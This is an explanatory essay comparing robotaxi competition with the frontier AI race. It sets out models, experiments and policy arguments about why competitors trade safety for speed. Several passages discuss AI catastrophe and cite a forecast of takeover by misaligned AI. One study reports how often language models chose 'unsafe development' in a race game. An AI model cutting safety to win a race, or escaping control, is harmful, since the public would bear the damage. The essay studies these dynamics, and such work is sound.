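# How robotaxi competition differs from the frontier AI race, and which of its lessons carry over

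## The two races and the argument for comparing them

A robotaxi is a car in a company-run fleet that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other companies. Companies in both fields are trying to get autonomous systems into public use ahead of their rivals. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, six years before OpenAI existed, and the robotaxi race has since produced a clear leader, two well-known failures and a long public record of accidents, permits and inquiries. Frontier AI has a shorter history, so people who write about AI policy often compare it with robotaxis. The question is whether what happened to Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla has any bearing on what will happen to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

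### Who is racing, and for what

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads the American robotaxi market by a wide margin, with roughly 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Its main American challengers are Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns. Zoox set out to win riders in San Francisco by offering free rides, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Elon Musk promised to sell "a few" Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, by the end of the month. Musk also said that Tesla staff still move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Abroad, Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) names the Chinese firms WeRide and Pony.ai as serious competitors.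 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Uber's self-driving unit each dropped out after a serious accident.

Robotaxi companies are competing primarily for fares. MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) mentions a forecast of a $19 billion market by 2030. Semafor reported that Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round in early 2026, so its investors presumably expect either a much bigger market after 2030 or that Waymo will win most of the forecast one.

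Self-driving companies disagree about how much an early start is worth. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (August 2026) that better AI alone will not let a newcomer skip the years of testing. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it has already done that testing. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting otherwise, each with a single neural network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands.

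The frontier AI companies sell access to models that write, program, answer questions and increasingly carry out computer tasks on their own. One model may serve schoolchildren and banks in many countries at once. The companies compete for subscribers and business contracts. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, including for AI research. They add that competition may push companies to release less to the public. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could turn a small lead into a big one, so the companies may be competing for more than customers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that such an advantage would be exceptional. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes him as saying that even self-improving AI would remain within reach of ordinary market and regulatory measures.

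That is fundamentally a disagreement about the prize, which is how much more a competitor earns by finishing ahead of its rivals than by finishing level with them. If two companies that finish level earn $5 billion each, and a company that finishes first earns $8 billion, the prize is $3 billion. A race is a competition in which arriving earlier is worth more, and this tempts each competitor to give up some safety for speed. Other things being equal, the temptation grows with the size of the prize.

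### Who compares them, and why

Dave Lee gave the popular version of the comparison in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2024) republished. In December 2020, Cruise began running cars without a safety driver in San Francisco, ahead of Waymo. Three years later, Cruise had lost its permit and its chief executive, and Waymo was preparing to take driverless cars onto Phoenix freeways. Lee concluded that a little caution can help, and he thought the lesson worth remembering at Google, which critics were then calling too slow in competing with Microsoft and OpenAI.

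*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a fuller argument that racing is an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and garment manufacturers all competed for a time at the expense of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to externalities, which are costs of a company's actions that fall on others and that the company therefore does not take into account. Customers could not easily judge how safe a product was, so owners gained little by spending money on safety. The races ended once inspections, liability or certification made companies bear the costs themselves.

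Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their modern example. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, deploys conservatively and has the best safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive and did worse. Critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. The safest company has also been the most successful. Waymo leads, while Cruise and Uber's unit have left the field. Narayanan and Kapoor think the connection is causal. They argue that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, and that safety also played a part in Uber's failure.

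Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla's outcome is not yet known. Waymo also had an early start and Alphabet's money, either of which might explain both its patience and its lead, since a company that does not need revenue next year can go slowly. Fortune (2024) left open whether Waymo had avoided its rivals' worst accidents through better safeguards "or mere luck". The Cruise case gives some support to luck, because a human driver in another car hit the pedestrian first.

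None of this refutes the causal claim, but it means the claim rests more on Cruise's loss of its licence, which was a regulator's decision, than on the correlation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role in self-driving as small but helpful, with light rules from several agencies backed by the threat of revocation. In Cruise's case the regulator carried out that threat, and by their own account this did much of the damage.

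They also give social media as a case that went the other way. Social media companies use a kind of AI, recommendation algorithms, to fill their feeds. TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, market forces arguably failed to bring revenue into line with the public good, and regulators were slow. Transport turned out differently partly because harm from a vehicle is fairly easy to trace to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Nobody can say with confidence what a feed contributed to the depression of a teenager who has been scrolling for years, and the research remains contested. Transport has also had more than a century to develop standards, though in the early decades of the automobile hardly anyone thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

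Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media, and they want regulation sector by sector. That is sensible for a hospital diagnostic tool, but it is less obvious what to do about a frontier model, since the same model can be used for both kinds of application.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the race to deploy AI applications. They worry much less about the race to develop better models, because they think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people put it to use. They concede that regulation would be harder if adoption outpaced officials, but in 2025 they had not seen adoption that fast in consequential tasks. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a company develops superhuman AI in the relative isolation of a laboratory. In their view, progress depends on feedback from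 real use, so Waymo's two decades of development are what one should expect. Robotaxis are a poor guide to frontier AI if *AI 2027* is right, because nobody can finish a driverless car without taking it onto the street.

Missy Cummings had already drawn a sharper warning from self-driving cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Cummings had been senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator. The article's argument is mostly technical. Driving systems and language models both make statistical guesses from training data, so both fail in ways that engineers struggle to predict. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus,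 and had rejected laser readings that gave the correct position. Cummings expected language models to have similar trouble whenever the world had changed since their training data was collected.

The same essay gives an example of an externality. Twenty Cruise cars lost contact with their operations centre and stopped, trapping another motorist among them and causing a huge traffic jam that delayed other people on the road.

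Parts of the essay are dated. Cummings wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you, which was a fair contrast when language models only answered questions. But Cummings also argued that without regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly, and that claim does not depend on the state of the technology. Cummings wanted agencies to set operating boundaries for AI and issue permits, and called it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause.

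Nathan Lambert, writing the same year in Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, saw robotaxis' public troubles as a useful preview of those he expected other widely used AI products to face. He also observed that people are more likely to notice a robotaxi blocking the morning commute than a fall in drunk driving.

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer base their policy on that second, unnoticed quantity in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the AV START Act and the SELF DRIVE Act, either of which would have created a federal framework for judging the safety of driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Unions, trial lawyers, insurers and safety advocates objected, and both bills failed. From 2018 to 2024 more than 278,000 people died in traffic on American roads. Frazier and Thierer concede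 that nobody can blame the opponents for all of those deaths, but they argue that excessive caution fills an "invisible graveyard". They expect the more than 1,500 AI proposals pending across the country to repeat the mistake. They want Congress to stop the states from regulating the development of AI models, partly so that China does not pull ahead.

The 278,000 deaths in the first sentence support this argument less than their prominence suggests, because Frazier and Thierer don't estimate how many of them driverless cars would have prevented. In January 2024 Waymo was still only preparing to drive without a safety driver on freeways in Phoenix, a city that had long been a test bed for the technology. That suggests the engineering delayed the cars at least as much as Congress did. The argument also depends on human drivers killing people at a known rate, so that someone could in principle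 count the harm from delay. To make the same case for frontier AI, one would have to say what is lost under the present way of doing things for each use.

### When a lesson carries over

An analogy that supports both more permits and fewer rules needs a test for which lessons carry over. A lesson carries over only if the mechanism that produced it is also present in the other case. Applying the test means writing down what happened as a chain of causes and checking whether each link exists in the other case. The two cases can differ in many ways that leave every link in place, but a difference that breaks a link is a disanalogy, meaning it affects whether a conclusion about one case holds for the other.

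Cruise needed official permission to run its cars in California. After an accident, it withheld some of the footage, and the authorities revoked the permission when they found out. The lesson also applies to language models, despite their physical differences from robotaxis, because no step in this sequence depended on the product being a vehicle. An official could also catch a software company leaving something out of a report.

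If an AI company needs no permission to release a model somewhere, though, officials there may be just as angry but have nothing to revoke, so the last step in the chain can't happen. The lesson might still hold if something else had the same effect, such as a court judgment or an exodus of customers. That would need separate evidence, because Cruise's experience provides none.

### Six lessons and four differences

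Writers on AI policy draw six main lessons from the robotaxi companies, sometimes outright and sometimes by the way they tell the story.

1. Companies with worse safety fall behind.
2. Expansion in small steps, each with official permission, contains mistakes.
3. Withholding facts from a regulator costs a company more than the accident itself.
4. One company's accident can stop its rivals.
5. Growth targets and launch dates weaken safety.
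6. Public counts of harm per unit of use, such as crashes per million miles, let outsiders check a company's claims about safety.

Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor all draw the first lesson. Lee's column also suggests the fifth, since he blames a rush to get the technology onto the roads and into earnings calls. The fourth is close to a worry at Waymo, where Thirumalai told Axios that the company was answering talk of AI shortcuts because public trust in the whole industry was at stake. Frazier and Thierer need the sixth because they want real-world results to decide policy, which requires somebody to publish those results.

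The first and fifth lessons are in tension. If unsafe companies reliably lost and their executives knew it, a launch date would give those executives little reason to skimp on safety. Both can be true if the penalty comes late or only sometimes, or if executives under pressure stop thinking about it. Uber, for example, kept its self-driving programme for two years after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

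People who doubt the comparison usually respond to all six by naming four differences. One is that a robotaxi company needs permits to test, carry passengers or charge fares in a given place, and they see no equivalent requirement for chatbots. Another is that robotaxi harm is physical and easy to see. A crash leaves damage at a known place and time, often with video from the car, whereas harm from a model may be scattered among users who never meet.

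The doubters also point out that a fleet is slow and expensive to scale up. Waymo must buy each car, fit it with computers and sensors, and hire people to assist it remotely. AI systems are software, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that anyone running software can copy it without limit. That paper leaves self-driving cars out of its scheme, on the tentative view that existing law suits them reasonably well.

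The last difference is that robotaxi markets are local, whereas a new AI model can go on sale in many cities on the same day. Waymo began gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later it opened San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). At the end of October it added nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas, including Nashville (Fred Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A rival that loses to Waymo in one city can still try to win another that Waymo has not reached.

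## What models and experiments say makes competitors cut safety

Because robotaxi markets are local, a company loses only a limited amount by arriving late. Its temptation to cut safety depends on the size of that loss and on how much of the damage it would have to pay for if a shortcut went wrong. Economists have built several models of races from these two quantities. More recently, researchers have turned one of them into a game, played first by paid volunteers and then by language models.

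### Who pays for a shortcut

Suppose a shortcut adds a 10 percent chance of a loss of 100, which is an expected loss of 10. A firm that bears 80 percent of the loss expects to lose 8, and a firm that bears 20 percent expects to lose 2. If the gain from speed is 5, only the firm with the 20 percent share takes the shortcut. If the gain is 12, both firms take it.

The general rule is that a firm takes the shortcut when

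gain from speed > share of the loss it bears × added chance of the loss × size of the loss.

The remedy depends on how much the firm gains from the shortcut. If the gain is 5 and the loss is 10, a court or regulator can stop the shortcut by making the firm bear more than half of the loss. If the gain is 12, the firm takes the shortcut even when it bears the whole loss, so someone has to shrink the gain or impose a penalty larger than the harm.

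A shortcut that gains a firm 12 and costs 10 can leave society worse off, because in a race much of the 12 is business taken from a rival rather than new wealth. Society is no richer when a customer signs up with one company instead of another. If the 12 were all new wealth, the shortcut would be worth taking.

A firm's share of the loss can also exceed 100 percent, because losing its permit after an accident may cost the firm far more than the victim lost. At a share of 150 percent, the firm expects to lose 15, so it would no longer take the risk for a gain of 12.

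The example treats the gain from speed as fixed. In a real race, the gain depends on what rivals do, and they are making the same calculation.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work usually starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

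The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

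The maximum capability μ shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1, which seldom changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10 but can let a mediocre team win if they only range up to 0.5.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that there are n teams at the same safety level s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, since the AI works with probability s and the team cares about the difference to the extent e. But the team was going to win one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain and the cost balance, which happens at

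s = μ / (e × n),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two bitterly hostile teams and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. In the formula, halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 4 and enmity is at its maximum:

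| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. Once capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind.

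One exception is that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Another is that more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* further narrows the result about information. Rivals relax when they learn that they are far apart and race harder when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in a decisive race, where a small lead makes victory very likely. In a less decisive race, public knowledge helps. Robotaxi competition looks less decisive, since a company with slightly better software does not win every city at once.

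The same analysis relaxes the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. The more the loser's conduct affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes. This version fits robotaxis better than the original model does, given the accidents involving Uber and Cruise vehicles.

The timing of the harm matters even more for the comparison. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster can happen only after a team has won, so carelessness never makes a team fall behind. Robotaxi accidents happen while the race is still on, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that Cruise and Uber lost their places because of poor safety depends on that timing. Some harms from frontier AI, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, would also come early enough to hurt a careless company, but a disaster caused by the first system powerful enough to cause one would come too late to do so.

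### Races in which rivals can respond

The teams in that model choose their precautions once, whereas real companies watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

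When risk is low, the firms race and can't sustain a joint slowdown. When risk is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. When risk is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

One numerical example falls in that middle range. If the two firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold, each gets 0.40 (in units of its starting profit) from permanent restraint and 0.34 from permanent racing, so both would prefer restraint. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down alone is therefore a mistake, though the loss is only 1.5 percent.

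Restraint therefore depends on each firm being able to see when its rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A longer delay lets a firm that secretly speeds up build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, if the risk also stays below a ceiling however far the firms race ahead, restraint lasts only when the delay is short enough.

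This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues concluded about information. The results differ because teams choose their level of safety once in their model and repeatedly in the newer one. Seeing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut safety, but it also lets the team threaten to race if the rival does, and that threat is useful only when teams choose more than once. AI companies make this choice repeatedly, so the newer model is the better guide on this point.

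Its conclusion is also a problem for frontier AI, because the period of internal use that Stix and Pistillo expect is the kind of delay that undermines restraint. Robotaxi companies are less able to conceal their progress this way, since they can hide their software but not their cars.

However, the model relies on the strong assumption that both firms know how large the risk is and exactly where the safety threshold lies. AI companies would have to agree on those things before one could tell whether another was behaving safely.

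*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses more on the number of firms. In the model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, resources shift from safety to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

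Past a critical number of firms, pursuing AGI becomes a bad bet for every one of them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

Nothing like this happens with robotaxis. A company that decides not to build them doesn't suffer when somebody else's car hits a pedestrian.

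Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on precautions. A government that limited computing power in a market with few firms could therefore make the outcome worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in merging firms, cautious public projects and binding commitments. They expect that if one company can convincingly promise to go slowly, its competitors will slow down as well.

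### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from the prize and how much from the risk each lab imposes on the others. The paper models three labs going through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

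If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of the same value, and one lab also wins a bonus worth three times as much. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the bonus. If three labs arrive together, each has a 33 percent chance, but a lab that arrives a year before the other two has a 55 percent chance.

The labs go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. First, a lab that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance at the prize. Second, its research adds to a danger that all three labs share, but the lab counts only its own third of the loss. Gan calls this second effect the hazard externality.

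Gan compares racing with a common rule, which sets one research share for all the labs so as to maximize their joint payoff:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
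| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |

Behind these numbers is a calculation about one extra month of delay. A month of delay is worth having if it reduces the accumulated risk by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For a racing lab the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later income, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the bonus as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the externality for 0.5 and the prize for 7.5. Under the common rule only impatience remains, so the labs accept a month of delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent.

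The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent under racing and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 points. How much of that gap is due to the prize depends on whether the prize or the externality is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent, leaving 39 percent of the gap attributable to the prize. The prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

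In the shortcut example, the firm gains 5 and bears 20 percent of the loss. It will stop taking the shortcut if its gain falls below 2 or if its share of the loss rises above half. Because either change is enough alone, the order determines which one is credited with stopping the firm.

Several of Gan's numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and adjusts κ until the labs in the model choose to do so. The model therefore takes an 18-month race as given, rather than predicting one, and calculates how strong the prize would have to be to produce it. Gan acknowledges that the calibration largely determines the prize's share of the hurdle.

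This result depends heavily on the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also tries 25 percent, the chance that forecasters at Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The prize then explains 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, for an average of 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality are enough to make labs race even faster than Gan assumes, without any prize. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys weren't specifically about a takeoff at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous than the average future, but the estimates are low enough to make the 91 percent look fragile.

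Another reason to think Gan understates the externality is that the common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which includes only the labs' own losses. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who own no part of any lab. Gan acknowledges that this benchmark differs from what would be best for society. In the shortcut example, each lab bears a third of the labs' combined loss but a far smaller share of society's.

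The results for a single cautious lab are discouraging. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement if the rule bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful about commitments by one firm. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the bonus is large relative to the business that every lab keeps; otherwise, they speed up.

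Requiring more safety work helps less when labs respond by racing harder. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about safety audits, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

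Complete openness would work much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them toward the same danger. They would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals see what they publish too.

Gan lists four limits. First, labs choose one research share and keep to it, their safety effort is fixed, and their income from customers doesn't count. Second, computing power grows at a set rate whatever the labs do. Third, safety research doesn't speed up as total computing power grows. Fourth, the inputs are illustrations, not estimates. The fixed research share is probably the most serious limit, because it rules out the threats and responses that sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's work. If labs can discipline one another, the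 51-month gap between racing and the common rule may be too large.

### Where robotaxis and frontier AI fall

A robotaxi company bears a large share of the harm when its car hits someone, because the victim can sue and a regulator may suspend the service. Cruise's loss of its permit suggests that a company can lose far more than the harm it caused. The company bears a much smaller share of the harm when its cars block traffic.

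The gain from speed is harder to judge. Having to buy cars for each new city limits it, but the amount investors have put into Waymo suggests they expect a lot from an early lead. A robotaxi company probably resembles the firm that bears 80 percent of the loss and gains 5 from the shortcut, but a company that expected one firm to take the whole national market would have more to gain.

For frontier AI, the share of the damage that a developer bears depends on the harm. A customer who gets bad advice from a model may be able to sue, much like the victim of a crash. But a catastrophe could cause more damage than the company is worth, and the company cannot lose more than that. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, it would bear at most 5 percent of the loss, however strict the law was.

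An AI company's gain from being first depends on whether self-improving AI would turn a small lead into a large one. If Narayanan is right that it would not, the companies are competing for customers who can switch next year, and the gain is moderate. If it would, the gain may be closer to 12 than to 5, and even full liability would not be enough to keep companies from cutting safety. So a frontier AI company facing a small chance of catastrophe resembles the firm that bears 20 percent of the loss or less, but nobody has measured its gain from being first.

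The shortcut example also shows that two of the six lessons conflict. One is that companies with worse safety fall behind, and the other is that one company's accident can stop its rivals. If an accident stops every company for the same length of time, the careless company loses money but keeps its position. It falls behind only if regulators and customers can tell it apart from its rivals.

### What people do in a laboratory race

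The models assume that companies calculate correctly. Experiments can at least check whether people respond to risk as the theory predicts.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) supplied the theory behind the main experiment. In its model, unsafe developers move faster than safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains, and developers imitate whoever is doing well. When the race is short and the final prize is large, the outcome depends on the probability of a setback. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, safe development prevails when that probability is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers cut safety even though they would be better off as a group if they all stayed safe. Below 33 percent, they cut safety and are better off as a group for doing so.

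Below 33 percent, players cut safety, which is better for them as a group. Above 78 percent, they choose safety, which is again better for the group. Between the cut-offs, they would all be better off safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. Regulation improves matters only in this middle range. Han and colleagues also find that players in some long races are more cautious than is good for them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people played a version of this race. It recruited 471 participants, and the main regression covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more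 in that round. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played unsafe might then lose everything, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

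Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but participants chose unsafe development 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent and 55.8 percent at 60, a difference far too small to be significant. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

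The scoring rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, playing safe throughout leads to a tie worth 59 points. A single unsafe move wins the whole prize and exposes the winner to only a ninth of the maximum risk. The expected value of making that one move is 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 points when it is 90 percent. The higher maximum strongly deters only people who intend to play unsafe most of the time.

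After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum, which played unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. In simple comparisons, this is barely significantly more than in each of the other two groups (p = 0.049 for both). The difference is not significant in the regression, which accounts for paired players influencing each other. The result is at most a hint that people respond to very large changes in risk.

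The findings that the researchers emphasize came from exploratory analysis, done after the planned tests had failed. In the clearest one, the odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just done so. That estimate comes from one of the simpler regressions, but the association stayed significant in the more complicated ones.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose safety in a round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. That association was significant in one full version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). After playing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely than those behind to do so again.

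Fernández Domingos and Han point out that even the result about the rival's last move is only an association, since each move depends on everything that came before it. The experiment also had no group without a rival and no group with a smaller prize, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe play or how much of it the prize explains, which is what Gan wanted to know.

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the shortcuts. This is closer to a robotaxi company losing its permit than to a catastrophe that destroys every lab. Han and colleagues report that the zones in their model stay the same when racers share the setback, but the experiment did not test that version. The experiment does not fully match the robotaxi industry either, because only winners could suffer a setback, while Cruise and Uber had accidents without winning.

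### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested language models on the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. Seven models played the two-player race 60 times each, counting each player's game separately. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 percent. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

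Players could have similar averages and still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into just three. People's choices depended mainly on the rival's last move. GPT-5-nano's depended most on the distance between the players, and two Gemini models' choices depended most on the stated level of risk.

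Neither people nor models behave as the evolutionary theory predicts. The main version of the theory predicts that 99 percent of play will be unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. Among people, unsafe play stayed between 56 and 64 percent at all three risk levels.

The researchers also tested whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The larger models may well do better, but the researchers did not test them this way.

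Races with three to five players did not produce a simple rule for how rivals affect safety either. With no special instructions, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which looks like fear of falling behind. With instructions from the upper end of a risk-taking scale, the pattern reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues treat all of these results as exploratory. Under the same race rules, simulated AI companies would seem cautious if the simulation used GPT-5-nano and reckless if it used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

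## Permit records: who must agree before a robotaxi or an AI model is deployed

In all of these models and games, competitors can speed up without permission, but a robotaxi company in California has to ask first. The lesson that expanding in small, permitted steps limits the effects of mistakes depends on the steps being small and on officials checking something relevant before each one. Waymo's latest expansion in California is a good test of both conditions.

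### One expansion, two agencies

On 14 August 2026, Waymo received permission to charge fares in the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, in Sacramento, and across Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). Two state agencies had to agree. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge people to ride in them.

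The DMV approved the larger area on 21 November 2025, along with a new vehicle called the Ojai. A company asks the DMV to approve an operational design domain, meaning the places, road types and conditions in which its cars can drive themselves. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV issues a permit if the application is complete and the department is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury.

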